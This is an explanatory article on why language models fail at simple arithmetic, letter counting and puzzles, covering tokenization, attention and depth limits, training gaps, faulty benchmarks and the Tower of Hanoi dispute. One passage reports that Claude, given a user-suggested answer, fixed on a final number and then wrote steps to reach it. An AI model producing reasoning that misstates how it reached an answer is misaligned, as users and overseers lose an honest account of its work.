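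In a sample of 50 problems the model got right and 50 it got wrong, more rules applied on average to the ones it got wrong, so the errors did not come from a lack of rules. Together, though, those rules gave slightly less support to the right answer. Some rules also have gaps. For example, a neuron that responds to most even numbers may not respond to 226. Such errors depend on the particular numbers and have little to do with how hard the problem looks to a person.

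Researchers at Anthropic found a comparable arrangement in Claude 3.5 Haiku when it added 36 and 59. One path through the model uses rough values, about 40 and about 60, to estimate a sum near 92. Another uses the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer ends in 5. Combining the two results gives 95. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's summary of the research, explains that models develop such strategies during training and are not programmed with them.

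This mechanism usually works because the rough estimate only has to be within five of the true sum. The numbers ending in 5 on either side of 92 are 85 and 95, and 95 is closer. If the estimate for another pair of numbers were off by six, the answer would have the right last digit but be wrong by exactly ten. Llama 3 8B makes errors that look like this when it adds several numbers. Its wrong answers tend to share most of their digits with the right one but can be far from it in value.

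*The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) describes another shortcut, used for handling carries in addition. People add from right to left, but a model normally writes the leading digits first, so it has to account for a carry before it writes the digits that cause it. According to the paper, models look only one digit ahead.

In 147 + 255, the hundreds digits add up to 3 and the tens digits add up to 9. A tens total of 8 or less never carries into the hundreds, a total of 10 or more always does, and a total of 9 does only if the units carry. Here the units add up to 12, so they carry, the tens become 10, and the answer is 402. A model that looks only at the tens digits and assumes no carry will write 3 for the hundreds. It can still get the last two digits right and answer 302.

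In random three-digit additions, the tens digits add up to 9 one time in ten, and the units then carry 45 per cent of the time. The shortcut would therefore get the hundreds digit wrong in only 4.5 per cent of problems. With four numbers to add, the units can carry as much as 3, so the carry into the hundreds is uncertain whenever the tens digits add up to a number ending in 7, 8 or 9, which happens three times in ten. These figures fit the finding by Baeumel and colleagues that the shortcut works fairly well for two numbers and fails for more.

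Models can show the same weakness when counting upwards. *Rune article companion* describes an experiment in which a Llama model continued sequences of 15-digit numbers. It had no trouble going from 314582706123453 to the next number. But after 314582706999999, where the carry passes through six nines, its best accuracy was under 19 per cent, and its most common error was to repeat the last number.

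These mechanisms don't explain every wrong sum. In the DVD problem, a missed carry would have turned 28 into 18, not 32.

Researchers also disagree about how much of a model's arithmetic is a collection of separate rules. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix, a curve like a spiral staircase. They propose that the models add by rotating along it, using what they call the Clock algorithm. On a clock with ten hours, for example, a hand that starts at 6 and moves forward 9 ends at 5, the last digit of 36 + 59. This single method works for all numbers, and its errors would come from imprecise positions rather than from gaps between rules. Nikankin and colleagues regard earlier findings of this sort as part of a larger mechanism. They also acknowledge that they looked for rules that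 people can recognize, and that models that read one digit at a time might work differently.

### What training cannot distinguish

The two accounts of addition are hard to tell apart, partly because nobody can inspect all the text these models were trained on. Bhatia's small model for the 15 puzzle doesn't have this problem, because he generated every training example himself. Before training, the model chose tiles at random, and most of its moves were impossible. After training on a million solutions, it solved almost every scrambled board but failed on the easiest ones.

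On those million solutions, a procedure that works on every board would have scored practically the same as a rule that works only on scrambled ones. The chance that a million random boards included the solved one was about one in ten million, so the model almost certainly never saw a board followed immediately by a full stop. A rule that the first token after the board is always a move would have been right every time in training, and it would explain why the model moved a tile when the puzzle was already solved.

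That rule can't fully explain the failures, because the model also failed on the board one move from the solution, where it correctly started with a move but chose the wrong one. Bhatia measured the model's choices and didn't identify the rules behind them. Still, the results show that a model can match its teacher almost perfectly on random test boards without having learned a method that works on every board. Test boards drawn the same way as the training boards could not have revealed the difference.

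The design of language models doesn't force them to learn shortcuts. In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained a small model of the same general type to add six-digit numbers accurately, then worked out which algorithms it used. They copied the relevant parts into a new model and trained it mostly on subtraction. The new model learned to add and subtract accurately, and it used the copied parts for both. So a network of this kind can contain a dependable procedure, at least when the numbers have a fixed length and the training covers little else.

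### People's shortcuts and new problems

People use shortcuts too, and some of them get the car wash question wrong. When Rapidata, a firm that collects human judgements, put Opper's question to 10,000 people as a choice between two buttons, 71.5 per cent chose "drive". GPT-5 did about as well, answering correctly in seven runs out of ten. If a trivial question is one that nearly any adult gets right, this one is not trivial, at least when people answer quickly. The trained raters in the study by Li and colleagues chose correctly in 96.5 per cent of judgements when a hidden requirement applied, though the researchers had kept only scenarios on which most raters agreed.

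The critic Gary Marcus replies, in Communications of the ACM's *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, that human mistakes do not excuse a machine that fails to carry the one. His reply addresses what people should expect from machines but doesn't explain why the errors happen. The human results are compatible with the shortcut view, and suggest that a fast response to a familiar cue can mislead people as well as models. But they weaken the claim that such errors prove a model has no understanding, since nobody would conclude that the 28.5 per cent of people who said "walk" have none.

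Models also solve new problems, which is a more serious objection to the view. GPT-6 Astra solved unpublished research problems in First Proof, and Bhatia's model solved boards it had never encountered, so neither can have memorized the solutions. These results contradict Toyama's remark if it means that models only repeat solutions from their training data. The remark is consistent with the results if it means that models recombine pieces of reasoning from the data, but that could also describe how a mathematician works.

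The view must make a narrower claim to remain testable. If shortcuts cause a failure, the wrong answer should resemble the right answer to a more familiar question, and the model should do better when the similarity between the two questions is disguised. Malek and colleagues found both effects with their altered puzzles, such as the one about chameleons. The results on variations of the Alice problem fit the view less well, because the variations differed only in a few small numbers and no well-known version obviously favoured one over another.

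Reasoning models can also replace a shortcut with a written procedure. A model that adds long numbers in writing, column by column, needs only sums of single digits, for which even a rough collection of rules may be enough. Reinforcement learning encourages written procedures, but only when a faulty shortcut leads to a wrong final answer. Even when a model writes out steps, it may not have used them to reach its answer. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* describes a maths problem that required the cosine of 23,423, which Claude could not compute. The user had suggested an answer, and Claude settled on the final number first and then wrote steps that led to it.

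The model that got the DVD sum wrong did not write out a running total (4, 7, 9, 10, 15, 18, 22, 28), which would have taken seven easy additions.

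## The view that tokens, attention and depth set the limits

On this view, language models make elementary errors because of three features of their design. Tokens hide individual letters and digits, attention can carry only so much information from one part of the text to another, and the number of layers limits how many operations can follow one another before the model has to write something. For example, a model that writes the sum of eight numbers straight after the equals sign has to produce it in one pass through its layers, whereas a person can keep a running total in mind. All three limits should cause failures that depend on a problem's length or notation rather than on how hard it looks to a person.

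### Letters inside tokens

Chatbots were once notorious for saying that "strawberry" contains two r's. According to *State Stream Transformer (SST)* (2025), the word usually splits into the tokens "st", "raw" and "berry". The model therefore receives three vectors rather than letters. To answer correctly, it must have learned from its training text that "st" contains no r, "raw" one and "berry" two, and it must then add those counts.

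Byte-pair encoding, the standard method, starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the most common neighbouring pair into a new token until the vocabulary reaches a set size (Singh and Strouse, *Tokenization counts*, 2024). The resulting splits have little to do with spelling. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) shows that different models split "strawberry" in different places.

Tokenization hiding the letters can't be the whole explanation. "State Stream Transformer" quotes a model that was told to count the Rs in "strawberry" step by step. It spelled out S-T-R-A-W-B-E-R-R-Y correctly, reported finding one R, and then answered two. Letters separated by hyphens are normally tokens of their own, so the model had every letter in its context when it answered.

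*SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models with 2 to 32 billion weights on tasks of this kind, including counting the characters in a word. Without thinking, the models were right 97.7 per cent of the time when an English word was a single token, but only 46.2 per cent of the time when it was six or more. With thinking, accuracy was 100 per cent for one-token words and 75 per cent for words of six or more tokens. A single token also hides its letters, so the models must have learned how long common tokens are. They had more trouble combining several tokens.

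Words with more tokens also tend to be longer, which may explain part of the drop. For most tasks, Larni and colleagues matched the English words with random strings of the same length, which split into shorter tokens (1.9 characters on average, compared with 3.2 for the words). Of 197 comparisons, 172 showed no statistically significant difference, and the random strings were easier in 23 of the other 25. If unfamiliar text were the main problem, the random strings should have been harder.

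*CharBench* (2025) reports that accuracy in counting a letter depended strongly on how many times the letter occurred, and less on how the word was split. Several models in SyntaxBench could tell almost perfectly whether a word contained a given letter. Both results suggest that models have more trouble counting letters than finding them. Small models may hardly count at all. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), they did about as well as random guessing, and the Gemma and Qwen models gave the same answer, usually 1, to most questions.

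Newer and larger models are better at counting letters. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports that the leading chatbots of late 2025 answered the strawberry question correctly but could still fail on slight variations, such as a misspelling with an extra r. The paper also presents signs that developers had trained models on that question. Its examples come from a few deliberate attempts to cause errors, so they don't show how often such errors happen. In SyntaxBench, accuracy at counting characters rose from 69.8 to 95.8 per cent between the smallest and largest Qwen3.5 models. Models in one family very likely split words the same way, so the tokens can't have set a fixed limit on accuracy.

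### Digits that do not line up

Singh and Strouse found clearer evidence that tokenization affects arithmetic. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 split long numbers into groups of three digits from the left, whereas people group them from the right. Adding commas to the numbers forces the models to group from the right too. The table shows both groupings for one addition, with bars between tokens and the commas left out.

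| Grouping | First number | Second number | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the left | 830 \| 208 \| 0 | 352 \| 945 \| 6 | 118 \| 315 \| 36 |
| From the right | 8 \| 302 \| 080 | 3 \| 529 \| 456 | 11 \| 831 \| 536 |

Commas make each token of the sum cover the same places (units to hundreds, for example) as the corresponding tokens of the numbers being added. Without commas, a sum that has one more digit than those numbers is split into tokens that cover different places from theirs. Adding commas raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.6 to 97.8 per cent and GPT-4's from 84.4 to 98.9 per cent.

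The alignment of the digits must have caused most of the gain, rather than familiarity with commas, which are common in real text. Separators such as "#" worked about as well as commas in the same positions, while separators placed every three digits from the left did not help.

When the sum had more digits than either number being added and the numbers were written without commas, GPT-3.5 was right only 8.25 per cent of the time. In nearly every wrong answer, the first three digits were correct and the fourth, which begins the second token, was wrong. The number of carries, which makes addition harder for people, made no clear difference. When GPT-3.5 repeated the problem with commas before solving it, it did nearly as well as when the commas were there from the start. So it had a method that worked, but whether the method succeeded depended on how the numbers were written.

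These models date from 2023, and developers have since used several ways of splitting numbers into tokens. Ni (2026), in *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, points out that a developer has to choose the tokens before training. A better way of splitting numbers therefore often can't be applied to an existing model, which has to compensate by other means, such as writing out its working.

### How much can pass between positions

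Once text is split into tokens, a model answers by using attention to gather information from earlier positions. *Lost in Transmission* (Schnabel, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2025) proposes that models can move only a small amount of exact information this way. The paper defines a simplified model, the bounded attention prefix oracle, to work out which problems would be hard under that limit.

Suppose we cut the input into two parts at any point. The second part has to produce the answer, and it can receive only two things from the first:

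- a summary of at most *a* bits, which the first part has to prepare without any knowledge of the second
- copies of at most *b* tokens, which the second part chooses by judging each token separately, without comparing it with the others

The first restriction matches real language models, where the vectors for early tokens can't depend on later ones. Both parts otherwise have unlimited computing power. A problem counts as easy if some fixed *a* and *b* are enough for inputs of any length, wherever the cut falls, and as hard if the amount needed grows with the length of the input.

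Looking up an item in a list is easy. If the list comes first and the question then asks for item 40, the model can answer by copying one token, without summarizing the list.

Graph reachability is hard. The input is a list of arrows between numbered points, and the question is whether they form a route from one point to another. In one test prompt, the arrows are 5→4, 2→0, 4→1 and 3→2, and the question is whether there is a route from 5 to 1. The route goes through 4, and both of its arrows include 5 or 1, so the second part can pick them out. On a longer route, the arrows in the middle include neither end, and whether one of them matters depends on the other arrows. The first part can't single them out in the summary either, because it prepares the summary before the question arrives.

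Schnabel and colleagues use a counting argument to prove that reachability is hard. A summary of *a* bits can take only 2^a values, so if the first part could contain more than 2^a different sets of arrows, at least two sets must share a summary. They construct sets for which the copied tokens can also be the same, then find an ending that makes the right answer "yes" for one set and "no" for the other. The second part receives identical information in both cases, so it must get one wrong. With m arrows, the size of the summary or the number of copied tokens must grow at least roughly as fast as the cube root of m.

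Deciding whether a list of zeros and ones contains more ones than zeros is also hard, although the size of the summary it requires grows much more slowly. The summary has to include the number of ones so far, which takes about log₂ n bits for a list of n items.

The researchers then tested large and small versions of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 on problems of four sizes, from 6 to 200, with 100 examples of each, and required the models to answer immediately. Most models did consistently well on the easy problems. On the hard ones, accuracy was low or fell quickly as size increased, and at size 200 no model did better than guessing. Everyday versions of the problems gave similar results: the models were much better at finding the one negative hotel review in a set than at deciding whether most of the reviews were positive.

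The theory predicts which problems are hard better than it explains why. For a list of 200 zeros and ones, the count takes only 8 bits, and a model's vectors, which consist of thousands of numbers, could easily hold it. Schnabel and colleagues therefore call the limit "effective" and acknowledge that they don't know its cause. Interference from irrelevant tokens, one of the causes proposed earlier, would fit. The theory also doesn't always match the results. Models did poorly at checking whether two lists of zeros and ones had a 1 in the same place, although the problem is easy in theory. The researchers attribute this to trouble keeping track of positions.

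### Why writing out the steps helps

A chain of thought reduces the amount of information that has to pass between positions at once. In the reachability test, each point had at most one arrow leading out of it. A model can write "5", find that the arrow from 5 leads to 4, write "4", and then look up the arrow from 4. Each step looks up and copies one token, which stays in the text for the next step to use.

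Schnabel and colleagues prove that a model using a chain of thought can solve any problem that a computer can decide with just a 2-bit summary and copies of 3 tokens. In the proof, the model imitates a simple computer by writing out the computer's full memory after every operation, so the number of steps may be impractically large.

In the experiments, a chain of thought of up to about 250 words helped the ordinary models only modestly, mainly on small problems. The reasoning models o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had no such limit, did very well even on the hard problems but often wrote thousands of tokens to answer a yes/no question.

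### A fixed number of layers

The third limit is on how many operations the model can do in sequence, each using the previous result, before it writes a token. At each layer, the vector for a token can draw only on results from lower layers, at its own position and earlier ones. A longer prompt gives the model more vectors to process in parallel, but the number of layers still limits the length of the chain. When the model writes a token, that token enters at the bottom layer and the chain can continue. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* describes a measure of this limit, based on the longest computational path that doesn't pass through readable text.

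The limit matters less when a problem can be split up. The seven additions in the DVD sum can be done in three rounds instead of one after another. Adding the numbers in pairs gives 7, 3, 8 and 10, then 10 and 18, then 28. A large model has dozens of layers, so depth alone probably doesn't prevent it from finding the total, but training may not have taught it to combine the numbers this way.

*Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) describes a similar failure in a six-layer model. The model could add two numbers almost perfectly. When it wrote out the steps for multiplying long numbers, it got the single-digit products and the zeros right but failed on the last line, where it had to sum as many as nine terms without intermediate steps. It scored zero on these problems. The paper attributes the failure to the number of layers, but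 the written output only shows where the model failed.

### What training missed in multiplication

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, looked inside models to find out why they fail to multiply two four-digit numbers without written working. Number the digits of the factors a and b from the units upwards, starting at 0. For each position k, let

tₖ = (the sum of all products aᵢbⱼ with i + j = k) + rₖ₋₁

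where rₖ₋₁ is the carry from the previous position. The last digit of tₖ is digit k of the answer, and the remaining digits are the next carry. For 34 × 12, t₀ is 4 × 2 = 8. Then t₁ is 3 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 10, which gives a 0 and a carry of 1, and t₂ is 3 × 1 + 1 = 4. The answer is 408.

The middle digits of a longer answer depend on many single-digit products. When two four-digit numbers are multiplied, the fourth digit from the right depends on ten such products, four directly and six through carries.

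The researchers trained a small two-layer model on 80,800 problems written with the units digit first. It got about 81 per cent of digits right but only about 1 per cent of whole answers. It learned the first two digits and the last one quickly, and the third more slowly, but never learned the four between the third and the last. A model with 12 layers did no better.

A second two-layer model reached 100 per cent. Its training examples at first included the written working, and the researchers removed a few more tokens of it on each pass through the data until none was left. When they changed one digit of a factor, this model's answer digits responded as multiplication requires, while the failed model's middle digits did not respond to some of the digits they depend on. A simple linear formula also recovered the running sum tₖ much better from the successful model's vectors than from the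 other's. The successful model computed products of digit pairs in its first layer, stored them at earlier positions, and collected them in its second layer.

To check that the missing running sum was the problem, the researchers went back to training without written working and added a second penalty:

total penalty = usual penalty + λ × error in predicting tₖ

where λ sets the weight of the second part. With this change, the two-layer model got 99 per cent of answers right.

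The result counts against the simplest version of the depth argument, since two layers were enough and 12 did not help. Limited model size is also an unlikely explanation, because a model of the same size could hold the method. Ordinary training settled on a partial method, and correcting only the final digits did not get it any further. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues that the difficulty comes from writing the numbers in a single line. If the digit products are laid out in a grid, each step needs only nearby values, and a model with 321 weights is enough.

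### What current models can do in one pass

State-of-the-art systems no longer fail at four-digit multiplication, although *Why can't powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?*, a University of Chicago news article about the study, says they do. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) showed models ten example questions with only their answers, then had them answer new questions immediately. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for six models on four-digit multiplication and on expressions with five to seven nested arithmetic operations.

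| Model | Four-digit multiplication | Nested operations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 99.3 | 18.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.5 | 99.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.0 | 51.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 92.0 | 23.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 65.7 | 61.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.2 | 23.2 |

The figures for the GPT models and Claude are less certain, because the researchers could not make those models begin directly with the answer.

Several models did far better at multiplication than at the nested operations, which look easier to a person. A limit on depth would explain this, because a model can compute all the digit products of a multiplication at once but can't apply an outer operation until it has the result of the inner one. GPT-5.5 was nearly perfect on both tasks, so these problems don't reach whatever depth limit it has.

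Models have improved more slowly at reasoning without written steps than they have overall. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures tasks by how long they take a person, and finds that the length of task models can manage without written steps has doubled about once a year. That is about half the speed of an earlier estimate for software tasks with written reasoning. Redwood Research attributes most of the gains since GPT-4 to written reasoning. Models may also still fail at very simple steps. A commenter on the LessWrong version reports that GPT-5.5, counting down without written reasoning, could not reliably replace multiples of 7 with another word, even below 100. This is only an anecdote, but it shows how a model can fail at a trivial step when it has to do something else at the same time.

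### Where the limits fall short

Design limits best explain why notation and length matter, including why commas affect addition and why accuracy declines on long lists. They also fit the DVD sum, which has one large unwritten step.

Some of the other failures occurred on tasks that need very little computation in a single pass. Deciding whether a word belongs to a set of four requires one lookup, but the models tested by Hergert and colleagues sometimes got it wrong. The four versions of the Alice problem needed practically the same attention and depth, yet GPT-4's accuracy on them varied widely. The car-wash question requires connecting only two facts, the errand and the distance.

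A fixed limit also cannot explain why the same model passes and fails the same prompt. GPT-5 got the car-wash question right in some runs and wrong in others, although the prompt's tokens and the model's layers were the same each time. If a task is near the limit, the right and wrong answers might be almost equally probable, so that the random draw decides between them, and a reasoning model may write helpful steps in one run and not in another. In that case, the limit explains only why the task is risky, not why a particular run fails. Most of the experiments in this section used a temperature of zero, which always selects the most probable token, so they could not measure how much answers vary between runs.

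These failures also involve a different loss of information from the one in the compression view. When a model fails to carry a running total from one position to another, the numbers are still in its context and it can use them again on the next pass, so writing out the steps can repair the loss. But if training never stored a fact in the weights, rereading the prompt won't recover it unless the model can work it out from something else or someone supplies it.

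Letter-counting errors can involve either kind of loss. A model that never learned the spelling of a rare token lacks information from its training text. The model that wrote S-T-R-A-W-B-E-R-R-Y and reported one R had the spelling in its context but did not use it.

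## The view that uneven training and faulty tests explain most of it

Some researchers blame many elementary errors on uneven training, weaker products or faulty tests, and doubt that these errors reveal a deep flaw in how models reason.

### Training where a machine can check the answer

Andrej Karpathy thinks people disagree about AI partly because they use different models. The Decoder reports that he describes one group that has tried the free version of ChatGPT or its voice mode and remembers the silly mistakes. Another group uses the newest models, which at the time included GPT-5.4 Thinking and Claude Opus 4.6, for programming, mathematics and research. He wrote that OpenAI's voice mode will "fumble the dumbest questions", while the company's top paid coding model can work for an hour and coherently restructure a whole program.

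The rest of Karpathy's argument concerns the strong models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, and training makes the successful attempts more probable. This takes little work if a computer can tell which attempts succeeded. A computer can run a program to see whether the program works, or compare a number with the known answer, but it has no comparable way to check an essay or business advice. Karpathy's general rule is that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to automate by this kind of training.

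If he is right, stronger models should make fewer elementary errors, and extra training on a type of question should remove the errors without making the model larger. Both predictions hold up fairly well. The strongest models did far better than the weakest on Humanity's First Exam. Nezhurina and colleagues trained a small Llama model to solve the Alice problem by giving it examples, without adding weights, so its earlier failures can't have come from having too few weights.

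The account also predicts that errors should be rare where answers are easy to check, which fits the evidence less well. Sums are among the easiest answers for a program to check, yet models still get them wrong. A program could also mark the car-wash question, which has a one-word answer, so difficulty of checking can't be what keeps such questions out of training.

Karpathy's defenders could reply that developers don't train models on every task whose answers they could check, and that training corrects rare slips slowly. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at each problem during training and learns from the differences between them. If it slips 1 per cent of the time, it gets all eight right in 92 per cent of cases, which leaves no difference to learn from. It learns more from harder problems, where some attempts fail and others succeed. A developer who wants the largest gains from a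 limited budget may therefore neglect the last few errors on easy problems.

This reply is plausible, but it changes the theory. Under the revised theory, the errors depend on which problems developers chose and how often the model failed on them, rather than on whether a machine can check the answers. Outsiders can rarely test this version because they can't see the training problems for most commercial models.

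### Errors that belong to the test

People write most benchmark questions, and some of the questions are wrong. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, examined 15 older benchmarks on which strong models already scored well. Many developers had stopped using such benchmarks because they assumed the remaining errors came mostly from faults in the tests.

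To check this, the researchers gave the questions to several leading models and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong answer keys and removed questions that were ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete. For example, one GSM8K problem starts with ten stalls of cows and then divides some new cows among "the twenty stalls". Another question asks whether a baby in a photograph is wearing socks, but the photograph doesn't show.

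The table gives the results for five of the benchmarks. The last three columns show how many errors each model made on the cleaned questions.

| Benchmark | Questions left | Share of apparent errors due to faulty questions | o1 (high effort) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SingleOp (one-step arithmetic) | 150 | 90% | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| SVAMP (short word problems) | 273 | 77% | 0 | 1 | 3 |
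| GSM8K (longer word problems) | 274 | 48% | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| MMLU high-school maths | 268 | 5% | 1 | 21 | 12 |
| Winograd (what a pronoun refers to) | 195 | 10% | 5 | 3 | 16 |

In eight of the 14 text benchmarks, faulty questions caused more than half of the apparent errors. A model that seems to fail on 3 per cent of easy word problems may really fail on less than 1 per cent.

The remaining errors are hard to dismiss. The researchers inspected each one, and their method tended to favour the models because they reviewed only questions that at least one model had been marked wrong on. If every model's answer to a faulty question matched the answer key, the question would have stayed in the test and counted as a success.

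The remaining errors include one on a Winograd question in which a person stirs coffee with a pen, which turns out to be a bad idea "because it got full of ink". Most models, including o3-mini and DeepSeek-V3, failed to identify "it" as the coffee.

Another error involved a problem about 67 classrooms of 66 students, who travel in buses with six seats. The June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly divided 4,422 by 6 to get 737. It then wrote that there can't be a fraction of a bus and rounded up to 738. This looks like a shortcut learned from school problems about buses, which often leave a remainder, but that doesn't explain why the error was more common when the answer had few divisors. On similar problems whose answer was prime, the model made this error 20 per cent of the time.

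When asked which of two events happened second, three other models, including Gemini 1.5 Pro, named the first event in over 85 per cent of cases. In one answer, Gemini correctly concluded that the Russians blocked Azov before the Treaty of Constantinople, then answered that the blockade happened second.

All these models date from January 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may not make the same mistakes. But faulty questions didn't cause all the errors on easy benchmarks, and the bus problem is the kind a program can check.

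### Apple's four puzzles

A much more public dispute about faulty tests began in June 2025, when Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple released *The Illusion of Thinking*. They argued that reasoning models suffer a "complete accuracy collapse" once problems become complex enough.

"The Illusion of Thinking" avoided standard maths tests because they can make models look better than they are. Human contestants did better on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination than on the 2024 one, which suggests that the 2025 problems were easier. Models did worse on the 2025 exam, possibly because problems from the 2024 exam were in their training data.

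The researchers used four puzzles instead, whose size they could control:

- In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg as a spare and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves.
- In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue checkers on a line swap sides by sliding into the one empty space or jumping over a checker of the other colour. This takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
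- In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present.
- In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks by moving only the top block of a stack.

The researchers compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without thinking, and DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 with its ordinary model V3. They ran each model 25 times on each size of puzzle and allowed the main models up to 64,000 tokens per answer. A simulator checked every move.

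On small puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models were more accurate. On large ones, accuracy fell to zero for both. As the puzzles approached the size at which accuracy collapsed, the reasoning models began to produce less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left.

Shojaee and colleagues then put the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, so that the models only had to carry it out. They expected this to help, because finding a method should take more work than following one. But the models still failed at about the same puzzle size as before. Checker Jumping gave the same result.

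The number of moves could not explain all the failures. Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly always solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. The researchers suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the training data may have included few of them. This explanation is close to Karpathy's, since it attributes the failure to uneven training.

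### Output limits and impossible crossings

The best-known reply is *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a short paper that Lawsen wrote largely with Claude Opus. It makes three main objections.

The most damaging flaw in *The Illusion of Thinking* is that some of its River Crossing puzzles had no solution. Six or more pairs can't get across in a boat that holds three people, but the paper counted a model's failure to do so as an error. The revised version keeps only puzzles with fewer than six pairs. It says its conclusion still stands because the models already failed at three pairs.

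Lawsen also argues that long Hanoi solutions exceed the 64,000-token limit. At about 10 tokens per move, 12 disks need about 41,000 tokens and 13 need about 82,000. Models sometimes stopped early and wrote that this was to avoid making the answer too long. Shojaee and colleagues responded by dropping puzzles with more than 12 disks.

Output limits can't explain the collapse itself, which began at seven or eight disks, because an eight-disk solution takes only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen concedes that most models failed well before the limit, and suggests that they stopped because they misjudged how much they could write. But the Apple researchers found that the first wrong move in an eight-disk puzzle typically came around move 40 of 255. A model that had only stopped early would have left a correct but incomplete list.

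Lawsen's last objection is that the models could produce a correct method. When he asked for a short program that solves the 15-disk puzzle, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 nearly always wrote a correct one. He ran too few trials to give a precise success rate. The program is also a standard textbook exercise, so the models may have done little more than recall it. Still, the result shows that they could write a complete solution that they failed to carry out step by step.

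Apple's researchers had deliberately ruled out such programs. They compare their test to a mathematics exam in which students must integrate by hand although software could do it for them. The restriction is reasonable for testing whether a model can follow a procedure unaided, but it makes the results a poor guide to what models can do with a computer. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) tested another task with many dependent steps. At the greatest depth, two frontier models answered at most 1 per cent of problems correctly without tools. When they could write and run code, 44 of 50 answers were correct.

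### What happened when others ran the puzzles

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro, running each version 10 times. For River Crossing, it used only solvable versions. The model solved these reliably with 100 pairs and a boat that holds four, and had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat that holds three.

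This is probably because a boat for four allows a simple routine. Two pairs cross, one pair brings the boat back, and nobody is separated from their agent. Repeating this moves 100 pairs in 197 trips. With five pairs and a boat for three, few sequences work, and the model has to search for one. Gemini could carry out nearly 200 moves in a row when each round was the same as the last. It also had little trouble with the smallest boats, so not all reasoning models of that year failed at three pairs.

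The rerun supported Apple's finding on the Tower of Hanoi. The researchers asked for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position reached so far, so that the model didn't have to write a long answer. Gemini still failed consistently at about eight disks. When two copies of the model took turns and shared a record of the game, they did worse, and often moved disks back and forth without getting closer to the goal.

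In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) let a model make one move at a time and see the resulting position before choosing the next. This did not delay the collapse either.

Yet other researchers have solved far larger towers with language models. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that made more than a million correct moves in a row, enough for 20 disks. The system used a separate model call for each move and, according to *LEAD*, chose the answer by voting. *LEAD* itself tested single moves with the solution method included in the prompt, and OpenAI's o4-mini got any given Hanoi move wrong at most 8 per cent of the time, with up to 12 disks. Solving the larger puzzle therefore required both dividing it into short pieces and catching the occasional wrong move.

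Newer models still seem to fail, but at higher levels of difficulty. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on nine puzzles. At the fourth level of the Tower of Hanoi, only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 succeeded. GPT-5 Pro failed there but did best on logical formulas. The study is weaker evidence than the others because its checker rejected any answer with a formatting mistake, so some failures may have had nothing to do with the puzzle.

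### What is left of each side's case

A steep drop in accuracy doesn't require anything to break at a certain puzzle size, though the word "collapse" suggests it does. Each extra disk in the Tower of Hanoi roughly doubles the number of moves. A model that gets 99.5 per cent of moves right would solve the five-disk puzzle 86 per cent of the time, the eight-disk puzzle 28 per cent and the ten-disk puzzle less than 1 per cent. Raju and Netrapalli offer accumulated noise as an alternative explanation to a collapse of reasoning.

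Shojaee and colleagues reply that R1 still collapsed when they ran it at temperature zero. It did slightly worse than when it sampled, solving almost no eight-disk puzzles instead of 18 per cent, so unlucky sampling is probably not the main cause. But a model can also assign the highest probability to the wrong token, and temperature zero doesn't prevent that.

One of Apple's findings is harder to explain by accumulated errors. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves of the ten-disk puzzle but went wrong before move 50 with 12 disks. The shortest 12-disk solution begins by moving the ten smallest disks to the target peg, so its first 1,023 moves are the same as the ten-disk solution. A model that was following the method should have been about as likely to get those moves right in both cases. Something about the larger puzzle changed how the model worked from the start. It may have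 switched to a worse method, or it may have cut its thinking short because the answer looked too long, which would fit Lawsen's argument.

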